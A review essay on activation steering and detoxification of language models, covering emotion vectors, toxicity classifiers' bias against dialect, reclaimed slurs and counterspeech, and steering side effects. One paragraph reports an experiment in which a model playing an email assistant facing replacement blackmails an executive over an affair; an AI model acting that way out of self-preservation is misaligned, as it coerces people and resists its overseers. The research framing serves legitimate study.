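When Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the 171 emotion vectors into ten groups by similarity, "indignant" and "outraged" fell into the same group of 25 as "hateful", "hostile" and "contemptuous". Vectors in such a broad group can still differ, but this one places the indignation that condemnations usually express alongside the hatred that detoxification is meant to reduce. The two main axes of variation among the vectors correspond roughly to how pleasant and how intense an emotion is. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large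 Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) also found this arrangement in open models. A toxicity vector that pointed mainly towards "unpleasant and intense" would include outrage at a crime as well as contempt for its victim.

It can be hard to tell from the "hostile" vector whether a model is representing a wrong or an objection to it. The researchers measured the vector while the model read descriptions of 64 activities it might be asked to do. The reading was highest for helping someone to stalk and harass a former partner, and it was also high for helping to defraud elderly people. The higher an activity's reading, the less the model tended to choose it over another (r = −0.74, on a correlation scale from −1 to 1). The high reading for stalking may reflect the stalker's hostility, the model's aversion to helping, or both, and the reading alone isn't enough to tell which.

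Two further results suggest that the effects of an edit depend on the layer and on whose emotion it targets. Readings at the emotion word were similar in early layers whether a user claimed or denied feeling the emotion, but in late layers the reading for the denial fell almost to zero. An intervention in an early layer might therefore affect a quoted or rejected insult much as it affects a sincere one. Sonnet 4.5 also represents the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's along nearly perpendicular directions. If hatred works the same way, an edit could stop a model from expressing hostility while leaving it able to recognise hostility in someone else. The model might then understand a hateful post but still respond to it weakly.

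None of these readings shows that suppressing toxicity also suppresses justified anger. That would require a toxicity vector to overlap with the anger vector, and removing the toxicity vector would have to weaken the model's text. Sofroniew and colleagues did, however, subtract the anger vector itself.

### Subtracting and adding emotions

In a dialogue from the paper's appendix, David is furious about his wife's infidelity, and Alice asks if she can help. Without steering, the model has David reply that he can't believe what his wife did and is "so angry I could kill her". When the researchers subtract the "angry" vector, he replies, "I am very happy. I am not sure what to do."

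A developer might want the edit to remove a violent remark, but it also removes the anger at a betrayal, which most readers would find appropriate. The edit doesn't leave David calm but hurt, either. Subtraction can push the anger reading past zero, as it did in the earlier two-trait example.

The same thing happens to a David who has just lost his grandmother. Unsteered, he says he feels lost without her, but when the researchers subtract "sad", he says he is "really excited about this". A third David, whose creditor has threatened to kill him, keeps more of his meaning. When they subtract "afraid", he still reports the debt and the threat but calls his situation "a bit of a bind", the same kind of softening as in the Xerose log. These are single samples, and a toxicity vector would have the same effect only to the extent that it contained anger, sadness or fear.

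Adding a pleasant emotion can remove a moral objection altogether. Asked to describe what it is like to help someone defraud elderly people, the unsteered model declines. With the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.3, it calls the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". (A strength of 0.3 means that the added vector is 30% as long as a typical activation at that layer.)

The "hostile" vector at the same strength makes the refusal sterner and adds a warning that fraud is a felony. At 0.5 the refusal becomes abusive, calling the user "a pathetic excuse for a human being". When the model is asked to describe explaining science in simple terms, a strength of 0.3 already produces a sneer about ignorance and insecurity. The same direction can therefore strengthen a condemnation or produce an insult, depending on the strength and the subject. A developer who had seen only the insults would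 have good reason to subtract the vector, but doing so might also weaken the condemnation.

The researchers found a similar trade-off when they tested sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They had the model respond to users with unlikely beliefs and scored how far it gave in and how unnecessarily harsh it was. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, while subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Adding "angry", "desperate" or "afraid" also made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

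One user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. The unsteered model disagreed politely and suggested a way to test the belief. With "loving" added, it treated the paintings as a gift. With "loving" subtracted, it disagreed more bluntly, and with "calm" subtracted, it swore at the user and told them to see a psychiatrist immediately. If non-toxic comments are calmer than toxic ones on average, steering away from toxicity also adds some calm. These results suggest that a model steered away from toxicity might object less to things that deserve an objection. But the experiment measured objections to false beliefs, and the model may respond differently to hate speech.

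The blackmail rate alone is a misleading measure of how anger affected the model in the blackmail experiment. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 played Alex, an email assistant that learns that the company is about to replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. In one such scenario, the unsteered model blackmailed Kyle 22% of the time. Across the evaluation, adding a little anger raised the blackmail rate, which peaked at a steering strength of about 0.025. At 0.1 the rate was lower because the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which still harmed Kyle but left the model without leverage.

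Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail. The unsteered model usually expressed some concern about the ethics of blackmail even when it went ahead. With the vector reduced, it sounded confident and expressed few moral reservations. Reducing an unpleasant emotion can therefore weaken restraint too. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so unpleasantness alone doesn't explain the results.

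Sofroniew and colleagues warn that suppressing every negative emotion might produce models that fail to recognise or respond to situations that deserve concern. They didn't test this. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, adds that training a model not to express emotions may teach it to hide them. The researchers found that the training that turned the base model into an assistant generally made its emotions less intense. It lowered the readings for "spiteful" and "enthusiastic" and raised those for "brooding" and "gloomy". These changes were similar on neutral and challenging prompts (r = 0.90). In the evaluation transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 still had an angry reading while reasoning about the request to exploit lower-income players, so a general reduction in intensity doesn't necessarily eliminate justified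 anger.

### Testing whether models keep kinds of good apart

The emotion study had no measure of how much overlap between anger and swearing is too much. The two go together in people as well, so a model that links them may be right. Cho and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing traits that people judge separately. People can recognise that an act is kind even when it is described in bad English.

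They started with 17 sentences about actions that ranged from saving a life to planning a massacre. They wrote four versions of each, with an increasing number of grammatical errors, for a total of 68. "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" becomes, in its worst version, "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes." A second set of 68 keeps the grammar correct and adds a morally irrelevant object. In the kidney sentences, the narrator notices a nurse's watch, a $25 Casio in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another.

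Two separate groups of 67 people rated the first set, one for morality and the other for grammar, on a scale from −10 to 10. Their ratings were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05). Moral ratings and the actual prices of the objects in the second set were also almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05). Models then rated the same sentences on the same kind of scale. If a model distinguishes morality from grammar and price, its moral ratings should also have a correlation near zero with its ratings of each.

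Many models didn't judge grammar separately from morality. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, gave morality and grammar ratings that correlated at 0.46. It rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, although the sentence has no errors. A sentence about spending "my retirement saving" on clean water for villages got a grammar rating of 9.29, although it should read "savings".

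Morality distorted Qwen's ratings of grammar and economic value, but its moral ratings stayed accurate. They matched human moral ratings almost perfectly (r = 0.97) and barely depended on grammar. Its grammar ratings correlated at just over 0.7 with human grammar ratings, but also at just over 0.4 with human moral ratings. Its estimates of economic value correlated more strongly with morality (r = 0.73) than with price (about 0.3 or less).

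Grammar didn't affect these models' moral ratings, and they rated a kind act no lower when it was described in non-standard English. This is mildly encouraging for how they treat dialect, but the test used jumbled errors that belong to no real dialect, and the models rated the act rather than the speaker.

The activations showed the same pattern. For each trait, Cho and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector from the activations on two contrasting sets of sentences, such as 48 about good actions and 48 about bad ones. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the 68 sentences' positions along the morality and grammar vectors correlated at 0.75. A sentence's position along the grammar vector depended on both its morality and its grammar, while its position along the morality vector depended only on its morality.

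The dot product of two directions is the same in either order, so it can't explain this asymmetry by itself. One possible explanation is that the sentences differ more in morality than in grammar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two directions have a dot product of 0.3, and that the sentences differ by 10 units in morality and 2 in grammar. Morality then shifts the grammar reading by 0.3 × 10 = 3, more than the 2 units from grammar itself. Grammar shifts the morality reading by only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If abuse and anger behave the same way, the stronger trait in a text will distort the reading of the weaker one much more than the reverse.

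The correlation between moral and grammar ratings doesn't seem to arise just because sentences about terrible acts and sentences full of mistakes might both be hard for a model to predict. For Qwen, it was still 0.40 on a set of sentences in which every level of grammaticality was equally hard for the model to predict. A more serious limitation is that all the moral variation comes from 17 actions. Some quirk of those actions could affect many models at once, although it evidently didn't affect the human raters.

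### Large models and the case against superposition

The amount of confusion varied widely between models. This table gives a selection, and in its first row the comparison is with human grammar ratings and actual prices:

| Rater | Correlation of grammar ratings with morality | Correlation of economic ratings with morality |
|---|---|---|
| Humans / actual prices | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 |
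| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The large closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, showed no real confusion between morality and grammar. But GPT-3.5, an older closed model, did badly, and Kimi K2.5, an open one, did well, so being closed doesn't explain the result.

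Good ratings also don't prove that a model represents grammar and morality separately. Cho and colleagues couldn't read the activations of closed models, but they tested two embedding models from the makers of GPT and Gemini. An embedding model turns a text into a single list of numbers, usually for search. In both models, positions along the grammar direction correlated much more strongly with human moral ratings than with human grammar ratings. A large model might have a similar overlap but separate the two in later layers. Steering changes the activations directly, so even if those layers can separate the two in ordinary text, they might not prevent side effects from an edit.

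Across the models, the number of parameters barely correlated with the amount of confusion (r = 0.03 for grammar and −0.08 for economic value). Cho and colleagues take this as evidence against superposition, reasoning that larger models should show less confusion if a shortage of dimensions were the cause. The width of the activations, a more direct measure of the dimensions available, made no difference either.

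The argument is incomplete because a larger model may also learn more features and so be just as crowded. The models also come from different developers who used different training data, which could hide an effect of size. Still, the result agrees with the calculation for random directions, which gives overlaps far too small to produce a correlation of 0.46. It also gives less reason to hope that scale alone will separate related traits.

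Cho and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from language itself, since people use "good" for deeds, sentences and purchases alike. They compared the base model with the instruction-trained version in three model families and found the overlap in both, so assistant training isn't necessary to create it. Anger and abuse share many more words and settings than charity and correct grammar do, so their overlap could be greater, but nobody has measured it with this design.

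### Removing the morality vector

A targeted edit can sometimes reduce this kind of interference. When Cho and colleagues edited the morality vector in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the model's grammar ratings moved closer to human ratings. Its economic ratings improved more, and their correlation with actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Two other open models gave similar results. Ratings of unrelated things, such as the size of animals, didn't change consistently, which suggests that the edit didn't just change how the model used the rating scale.

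The study calls the edit ablation, but it goes further than ablation as defined earlier. It removes the component along the vector twice:

h′ = h − 2(h·d)d, with d the morality direction, of unit length

The researchers subtracted the morality component twice, so a reading of 5 becomes −5 instead of 0. They did this because removing it once didn't reliably change the model's moral ratings.

The invented numbers from before show why the success of this edit is puzzling. If m is a sentence's morality and g its grammatical quality, the grammar reading is g + 0.3m. Removing the morality component once changes the reading to 0.91g, which no longer depends on morality. Removing it twice gives 0.82g − 0.3m, so the interference should return with the opposite sign. Later layers may recompute some of the moral content from the rest of the activation, which would cancel part of the reversal. The simple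 picture of overlapping directions doesn't fully explain why the model's ratings improved.

The correlation between two vectors can also depend on the layer. In Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions along the morality and economic vectors had a correlation of 0.37 at layer 9 but −0.80 at layer 17. If the correlation between toxicity and anger changed sign in the same way, subtracting toxicity might reduce anger at one layer and increase it at another.

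The edit in this study improved Qwen's estimates of what a watch costs but worsened its moral judgements. On 464 moral scenarios from earlier research, the correlation between Qwen's ratings and human ones fell from 0.92 to 0.68. This matters for justified speech because a model needs to judge right and wrong to condemn anything. Removing toxicity could still improve some judgements. For example, a model that wrongly treats a dialect as hostile might assess its speakers more fairly once the toxicity direction stopped interfering, but this has not been tested.

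Researchers could easily apply this design to toxicity. They could write sentences in which anger and abuse vary independently, such as a calm slur and a furious defence of its target, and check with human raters that the two are uncorrelated. They could then measure how strongly a toxicity vector responds to anger alone, and whether removing the vector weakens the furious defence more than it weakens a neutral text of the same length, such as a recipe.

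## Evidence from text: what toxicity classifiers and detoxified models get wrong

Overlapping directions inside a model put justified speech at risk but don't show that any is lost. Studies of text give more direct evidence of loss. Researchers have counted how often classifiers flag harmless sentences and measured which kinds of writing a language model handles worse after detoxification. Most of this work dates from 2020 and 2021, before activation steering was common. Its methods share mainly their labelled data with steering and differ from it in important ways.

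### Dialect and swearing in the labels

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined 86,000 tweets from a widely used collection. Annotators had labelled each tweet hateful, abusive or neither after seeing only its text, not the author's profile or the conversation. Zhou and colleagues merged the hateful and abusive tweets into one toxic class of 32,000 and measured how strongly the toxic label correlated with certain words and with African American English.

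The correlation was 0.67 for swearwords, 0.41 for African American English, 0.26 for slurs and other potentially offensive identity words, and 0.04 for neutral identity words such as "gay" or "Muslim". About a quarter of the tweets contain a swearword, so a correlation of 0.67 implies that roughly 63% of the toxic tweets and 3% of the non-toxic ones contain one.

Some of the correlation with swearing reflects real abuse, but the correlation with dialect is harder to defend. For example, the annotators labelled the tweet "Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!" toxic, though "fuck with" here means "like".

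A classifier trained on these labels was 94% accurate overall. But among tweets the annotators considered non-toxic, it flagged 65% of those with swearwords, 17% of those in African American English and 10% of those with neutral identity words. It also flagged 86% of those with slurs or similar words, though the reported percentages suggest this was only 12 of 14 tweets.

These rates probably understate the problem with dialect. If an annotator wrongly labelled a harmless tweet toxic and the classifier flags it, the flag counts as correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore also ran the classifier on 12,000 tweets whose authors had stated their race. It flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors. Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so the comparison assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

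Correcting the labels helped more than correcting the classifier. Training the classifier to rely less on swearwords reduced false alarms on swearing from 65% to 44%, but lowered overall accuracy to about 90%. For dialect, the researchers had GPT-3, an early large language model, rewrite the tweets in the English more typical of white Americans. If a tweet labelled toxic became non-toxic when rewritten, they changed its label, as happened with 954 of 8,260 tweets. Relabelling reduced false alarms on African American English from 16.8% to 12.7%, and the gap between Black and white authors from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points. The best method that only discarded training examples lowered false alarms almost as much, to 13.7%, but left the racial gap at 5.3 points.

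### Errors on counterspeech, slurs and swearing

A classifier's average accuracy doesn't show which kinds of justified speech it gets wrong. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests for this. The researchers interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 3,728 short sentences, 1,165 of them harmless but similar in wording to hateful ones. Five annotators checked each sentence, and the researchers discarded any whose label was unclear.

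They tested two classifiers based on BERT, a small language model, which they trained on separate collections of tweets. They also tested SiftNinja, a commercial moderation service, and Perspective's score for identity attacks, with a cut-off of 0.5. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each one misclassified:

| Kind of sentence | BERT, first dataset | BERT, second dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
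|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless swearing | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 60.5 | 66.7 | 71.6 | 81.5 |
| Objections that quote hate | 73.4 | 67.1 | 84.4 | 20.2 |
| Objections that refer to hate | 70.9 | 70.2 | 81.6 | 20.6 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 87.2 | 88.0 | 96.2 | 3.8 |
| All hateful sentences | 24.5 | 34.5 | 10.5 | 91.0 |

The objections to hate are mostly calm, typically telling someone to stop calling a group disgusting, so tone doesn't explain the errors. The classifiers seem to respond to the hateful words even when the writer rejects them. SiftNinja looks better on counterspeech only because it flags so little, and it was still more likely to flag objections to hate (about 20%) than hateful sentences (9%).

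The second BERT classifier did almost perfectly on swearing, whereas the classifier of Zhou and colleagues flagged most harmless tweets with swearwords. Both learned from the same collection of tweets, but Röttger and colleagues counted only the hateful tweets as positive examples and grouped the abusive ones with the harmless ones. The comparison is rough, because one test used invented sentences and the other real tweets, but it suggests that a narrower label can keep a classifier from flagging harmless swearing while it still flags counterspeech.

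HateCheck has no separate test for explanations of what a slur means. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends it to other languages, keeps the sentences with counterspeech and harmless swearing but drops those with reclaimed slurs, because most of the other languages have no direct equivalents.

### Newer classifiers

Newer systems still handle reclaimed slurs poorly. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used 300 social media posts, a third containing the n-word, a third a slur for gay men and a third "bitch". At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The researchers compared these judgements with those of four moderation classifiers and four general language models, including GPT-4o, with Perspective as an older baseline.

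They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across all three words, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. On the n-word, only one system scored above zero, at 0.04. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that labeled every post "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than almost every system.

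The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The human judges were told to assume that the author belonged to the group in question, while some of the classifiers received only the post. WildGuard was designed for requests to chatbots, and it flagged nearly all the derogatory posts too. Most of the systems also date from 2024, so the best current models may do better. But the order of difficulty matches the results from 2020, when Perspective misclassified every reclaimed use of the n-word but only 27% of the reclaimed uses of "bitch".

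Explaining reclaimed speech to a classifier helped to a limited extent. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy given to ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms). But the model also rated derogatory posts as less likely to be violations, lowering their probability by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed posts. So some of the improvement came from greater leniency towards slurs in general.

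Mistaking harsh language for hate speech also remains a common error. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, an average of 38% were profane or aggressive but targeted no protected group. Many of these may still have been abusive towards an individual, so the 38% doesn't measure justified speech. Raising the cut-off doesn't remove the error, because these tweets were already among the highest scorers.

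### An apparent difference that came from one word

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) incidentally found a keyword effect in *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin*. They had 403 American adults debate GPT-4o for three rounds on either government surveillance or the claim that social media makes people stupid. They scored the participants' 1,209 messages with toxic-bert, the main classifier in Makarov's steering experiments.

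In the raw scores, the odds of toxicity were about 3.6 times as high in the social media debates as in the surveillance debates, and they fell steeply over the three rounds. When the researchers replaced words from the debate topics, such as "stupid" and "surveillance", with neutral paraphrases, the difference between topics shrank by about 90%, to a ratio of about 1.2, and the decline over the rounds disappeared. Participants had repeated the phrase "makes people stupid" at the start and used it less later, which in the raw scores looked like people starting out hostile and calming down.

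Masking could also have hidden real insults, but only 10 of the messages disparaged the AI or its origin. A separate emotion classifier found no difference in anger between the topics in the raw text, but it found more anger in the surveillance debates after the researchers masked the keywords.

This matters for steering because an edit that only made a model avoid the word "stupid" would have lowered toxic-bert's scores, as the later rounds did. Liu and colleagues studied human messages, and their text analysis was exploratory. But steering researchers could apply the same check to their models' output by masking a few common words in both the steered and unsteered text and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

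### Four ways of detoxifying GPT-2

A classifier's mistakes affect what a language model writes once developers use the classifier, or its training data, to change the model. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested this with GPT-2 medium and four methods, all using labelled comments from Jigsaw:

- DAPT continues the model's training on non-toxic comments.
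- PPLM trains a toxicity classifier on the model's activations, then uses it to adjust those activations repeatedly during generation.
- GeDi combines the model's word probabilities with those of a second, smaller model trained for the purpose.
- Filtering generates ten continuations and returns the one that a classifier scores as least toxic.

The researchers measured the detoxified models' perplexity on three sets of tweets to see which text the models predicted worse. One set was in African American English, another expressed the same content in White-aligned English (their term for the variety more typical of white Americans), and the third mentioned minority identities. They used Perspective to exclude toxic tweets from all three sets, so a method that suppressed only toxic text should have left the perplexity unchanged.

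PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-aligned English and by 4.3 on the tweets with identity mentions. Perplexity also rose disproportionately on African American English. Filtering doesn't alter the model's probabilities, so this test can't detect its effects.

With GeDi, the gap between dialects grew as the intervention got stronger. Perplexity on African American English was about three times as high as on White-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high with strong detoxification. We can infer little about a usable model from that ratio, because GeDi's default strength gave nearly infinite perplexities and the researchers used a hundredth of it for their main comparison. PPLM's figures better show the effect of a moderate intervention.

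Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare continuations of 100 half-finished tweets, 50 in each dialect. They judged all four methods less toxic than the original GPT-2, but quality was consistently lower for the prompts in African American English. The biggest drop was in staying on topic, where they preferred GeDi only half as often for African American English as for White-aligned English.

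In one prompt, the writer confronts a man who is disrespecting a woman. PPLM continues the White-aligned version with the writer trying "to get him to leave me alone", and the African American English version with a remark about being from Michigan. Neither continuation is toxic, but the second drops the confrontation. The original model had continued both versions with crude remarks about sex, so in this case detoxification didn't remove a justified rebuke that the model would otherwise have written.

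### Losses in a larger model

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found similar effects in a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They trained several versions on web pages, after removing pages that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the pages. They also tested PPLM and a filter on the model's output.

The strictest training filter raised the loss per token, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, from 2.30 to 2.47 on pages with a toxicity score below 0.1 and from 2.62 to 3.52 on pages scoring 0.5 or more. Perplexity therefore rose by about 20% on the low-scoring pages and about 150% on the high-scoring ones. Detoxification is meant to cause much of that second increase, but the high-scoring pages also include any that Perspective wrongly scores as toxic.

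Before filtering, the model's loss was 5.53 on tweets in African American English and 4.77 on tweets in White-aligned English. Filtering widened the gap by raising the loss more on African American English. It also created new weaknesses, which Welbl and colleagues found by comparing Wikipedia sentences about different groups of people. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more on sentences about female actors. Among ethnic groups, filtering raised the loss most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

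Human raters agreed that detoxification worked. But after strong detoxification, they considered most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Reducing the scores further at that point would remove more harmless text.

Perspective's scores also differed from the human ratings on dialect. The researchers used tweets as prompts and generated 25 continuations of each. Even after filtering, Perspective classified at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the prompts in African American English and 14% of those in White-aligned English. Human ratings of a smaller sample showed no such gap, with average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 of 0.02 (standard error 0.03) for African American English and 0.04 (standard error 0.04) for White-aligned English.

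Ordinary quality checks would have missed most of this. Ratings for grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt differed from those of the original model by at most 4%. Average loss can also hide the near-disappearance of a topic. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by more than

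−ln(ε)/n

Suppose a filter rejects 99% of the 100-token texts about some group. Then ε is 0.01, and the loss on those texts rises by at most 4.6/100, or 0.046. That is far less than the 0.17 increase on the least toxic web pages, even though the model would almost never produce such a text. The proof concerns output filters, but Welbl and colleagues think similar concerns apply to other methods. A small change in perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a steered model can still write condemnations.

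### How far the results apply to steering

A steering vector made from the same labels would inherit their correlations, because a difference-in-means vector weights each feature by its average difference between toxic and non-toxic texts. In Zhou and colleagues' tweets, that difference is about 0.60 for the presence of a swearword. For features that aren't simply present or absent, the correlation r gives the difference in standard deviations:

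difference = r/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of toxic texts

With 32,000 toxic tweets out of 86,000, p is 0.37 and √(p(1 − p)) is 0.48. The toxic tweets therefore differ from the others by about 0.84 standard deviations in African American English (r = 0.41) and about 0.09 in neutral identity words (r = 0.04). If a model represents these properties along directions, a vector built from the tweets would contain a lot of swearing and dialect and very little of the neutral identity words. Subtracting it would push the model away from African American English, even in harmless messages.

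The proportions will differ in the Jigsaw comments that steering researchers often use. Makarov's selection leaves out many borderline comments, which might reduce the contamination. But Xu and colleagues also dropped the comments raters disagreed on most (those that 10% to 50% of raters had called toxic), and the bias remained.

PPLM is the closest of these methods to activation steering, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged and pushes its activations away from what a classifier labels toxic. Its uneven effect on identity mentions is therefore the most relevant of these results. But PPLM recalculates its adjustment as it generates, and includes a penalty that keeps its word predictions close to the original model's. A fixed steering vector has no such penalty, so it could do more damage to harmless text.

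The other methods provide weaker evidence. Continued training and filtered training data change what a model learns, and a model trained on little text in a dialect will write it badly. A steered model's weights still encode what it learned about the dialect. Output filters don't change the activations, and GeDi's results depend partly on how well its second model handles each dialect. All the language models in these experiments are also small and old by current standards, and GPT-2 was already much worse at African American English before detoxification. A stronger model might separate dialect from abuse more clearly.

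Researchers could easily test this by measuring a steered model's perplexity on the paired tweets that Xu and colleagues used. The tweets in each pair have the same content, so a larger increase in perplexity for one dialect would suggest that dialect is the cause. Testing the effect on justified condemnation would require new material, because none of these experiments on language models measured it separately.

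### Whether hostile counterspeech is worth keeping

Suppressing harsh speech is sometimes reasonable, because a reply that condemns hate can itself be abusive, and a developer might prefer a model that objects calmly. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, studied such replies in 104 Reddit forums devoted to hate. The counterspeech was less toxic than hate speech but 88% more toxic than replies that were neither. The scores came from Perspective, which often mistakes quoted hate for an attack. The researchers therefore removed quotations and replaced common slurs with neutral terms. The result hardly changed, so the hostility wasn't just an effect of a few keywords, unlike the hostility in the debates about social media.

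The more toxic a reply was, the more likely it was to receive a toxic answer. This held for every kind of reply, so hostile counterspeech may make an argument worse. But an already heated discussion could also produce both the hostile reply and the hostile answer, and this part of the analysis didn't separate the two explanations.

To study longer-term effects, Hickey and colleagues compared newcomers whose first comments were hateful and otherwise similar. Receiving counterspeech made a newcomer about 2 percentage points less likely to post in another discussion in the forum. Whether the counterspeech was toxic made no significant difference to this effect. Non-toxic counterspeech alone also produced a 2-point reduction. For toxic counterspeech alone, the estimate was an increase of 12.7 points, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

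These results give a developer some reason to remove hostility from counterspeech, since the calm version worked and the hostile version had no proven advantage, but no reason to remove the objection itself. A detoxified model that answered hate with a bland remark would avoid a fight but might lose the deterrent effect. The study measured only whether newcomers stayed, and people may condemn hate for other reasons, such as supporting its targets.

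Politeness doesn't reliably prevent hostility either. *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (Seckin, Truong and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.4 million Reddit posts with between five and ten comments each. About 8% of the posts were toxic, 53% received at least one toxic comment, and 6% fit both descriptions. So about three-quarters of the toxic posts attracted toxic comments, as did about half of the others. The correlation between a post's toxicity and that of its comments was weak, at 0.26. Making harsh posts milder might help a little, but toxic posts were rare, and nearly nine in ten of the posts that attracted toxic comments were not toxic themselves.

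Welbl and colleagues make a similar argument for accepting the loss of reclaimed slurs. They say that a language model has no identity, so they don't consider it safe for one to produce them, even if members of the targeted group can use them safely. They accept that this would be wrong for some applications. An example might be a model that helps someone write in their own voice, where the identity that matters is the user's.

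Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) argue in *Redefining Toxicity* that the usual definitions of toxicity are too broad. They say a definition based on hateful ideas can cover legitimate political disagreement, and one based on people's dignity can cover legitimate criticism. If they are right, a detoxified model could lose such criticism even if its classifier applied the definition perfectly. Better labels wouldn't help, because the annotators would follow the same definition.

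Berezin and colleagues propose judging a message's toxicity by its reception, which they measure as the share of replies that are negative. They tested this on a large Reddit forum whose guidelines encourage African American English, and counted a post as toxic if at least half its replies were negative. Perspective, OpenAI's moderation system and two versions of an open classifier had F1 scores of only 0.33 to 0.35, while a model trained to predict the forum's replies reached 0.69. The low scores show that the existing classifiers predict disapproval badly, which isn't quite the same as being wrong about toxicity.

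Berezin and colleagues' measure, which is based on the audience's reaction, would probably protect dialect and reclaimed words in a forum where people use them, since other members wouldn't object. It could treat condemnation of hate much worse. In the forums that Hickey and colleagues studied, even mildly worded counterspeech drew more toxic answers than other mild replies did. The measure could therefore rate a calm objection to hate as toxic because the people being criticised disliked it. Berezin and colleagues recognise that a community's disapproval isn't a moral judgement, and they advise against suppressing messages based on the score alone.

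## Evidence from steering experiments: what else changes when one trait is steered

Most of the losses found in GPT-2 and in Welbl and colleagues' larger model came from methods other than activation steering. Steering experiments are a closer test because researchers can push a model along one direction and measure what else changes. Most steer refusal, personality or emotion rather than toxicity, but they can still show whether a vector meant for one trait tends to change related ones, and whether the usual quality checks would detect those changes.

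### Efficacy and specificity

A steering vector has efficacy if it changes the intended trait, and specificity if it changes only that trait. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity into three kinds:

- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays the same.
- Robust specificity means that the related behaviour also survives on inputs unlike those behind the vector.

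When a model is steered away from toxicity, perplexity and MMLU scores measure general specificity. Control specificity is whether the model can still condemn a crime or answer a racist. Robust specificity is whether it can still do so in a dialect or setting missing from the data used to build the steering vector. Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Most were tested only for fluency or exam scores, if at all. Only one was fully tested for effects on related behaviour, another was partially tested, and none was tested for robustness.

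In their main experiment, they tried to reduce over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They wanted to keep the model's refusals of requests that really are harmful. They applied five steering methods to four open chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and gave each method examples of the refusals to keep.

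Steering mostly did not reduce fluency or scores on MMLU and a maths test. The one clear exception was a vector trained directly on example answers, which cut Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. Steering usually did not reduce refusal of harmful requests either, but it sometimes did so even when general scores barely changed. In Llama-3.2-3B, difference-in-means steering raised compliance with harmless requests from 68% to 100% and hardly changed MMLU accuracy, but the safety score on harmful requests fell from 0.95 to 0.87.

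A method called partial orthogonalisation did better. It computes one vector for over-refusal and another for justified refusal, then removes the part of the first that lies along the second. In the same model, it raised compliance to 96% and left the safety score at 0.96. The equivalent for toxicity would be to remove the part of the toxicity vector that lies along a condemnation vector, as in the two-trait example. This result suggests that such an edit can work when researchers have examples of what they want to protect.

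However, steering weakened the safety behaviour in all four models when the inputs changed, for example when a user disguised a harmful request. This happened even with partial orthogonalisation. A steered model might likewise pass a test on typical condemnations but fail on less familiar ones.

### How far the side effects reach

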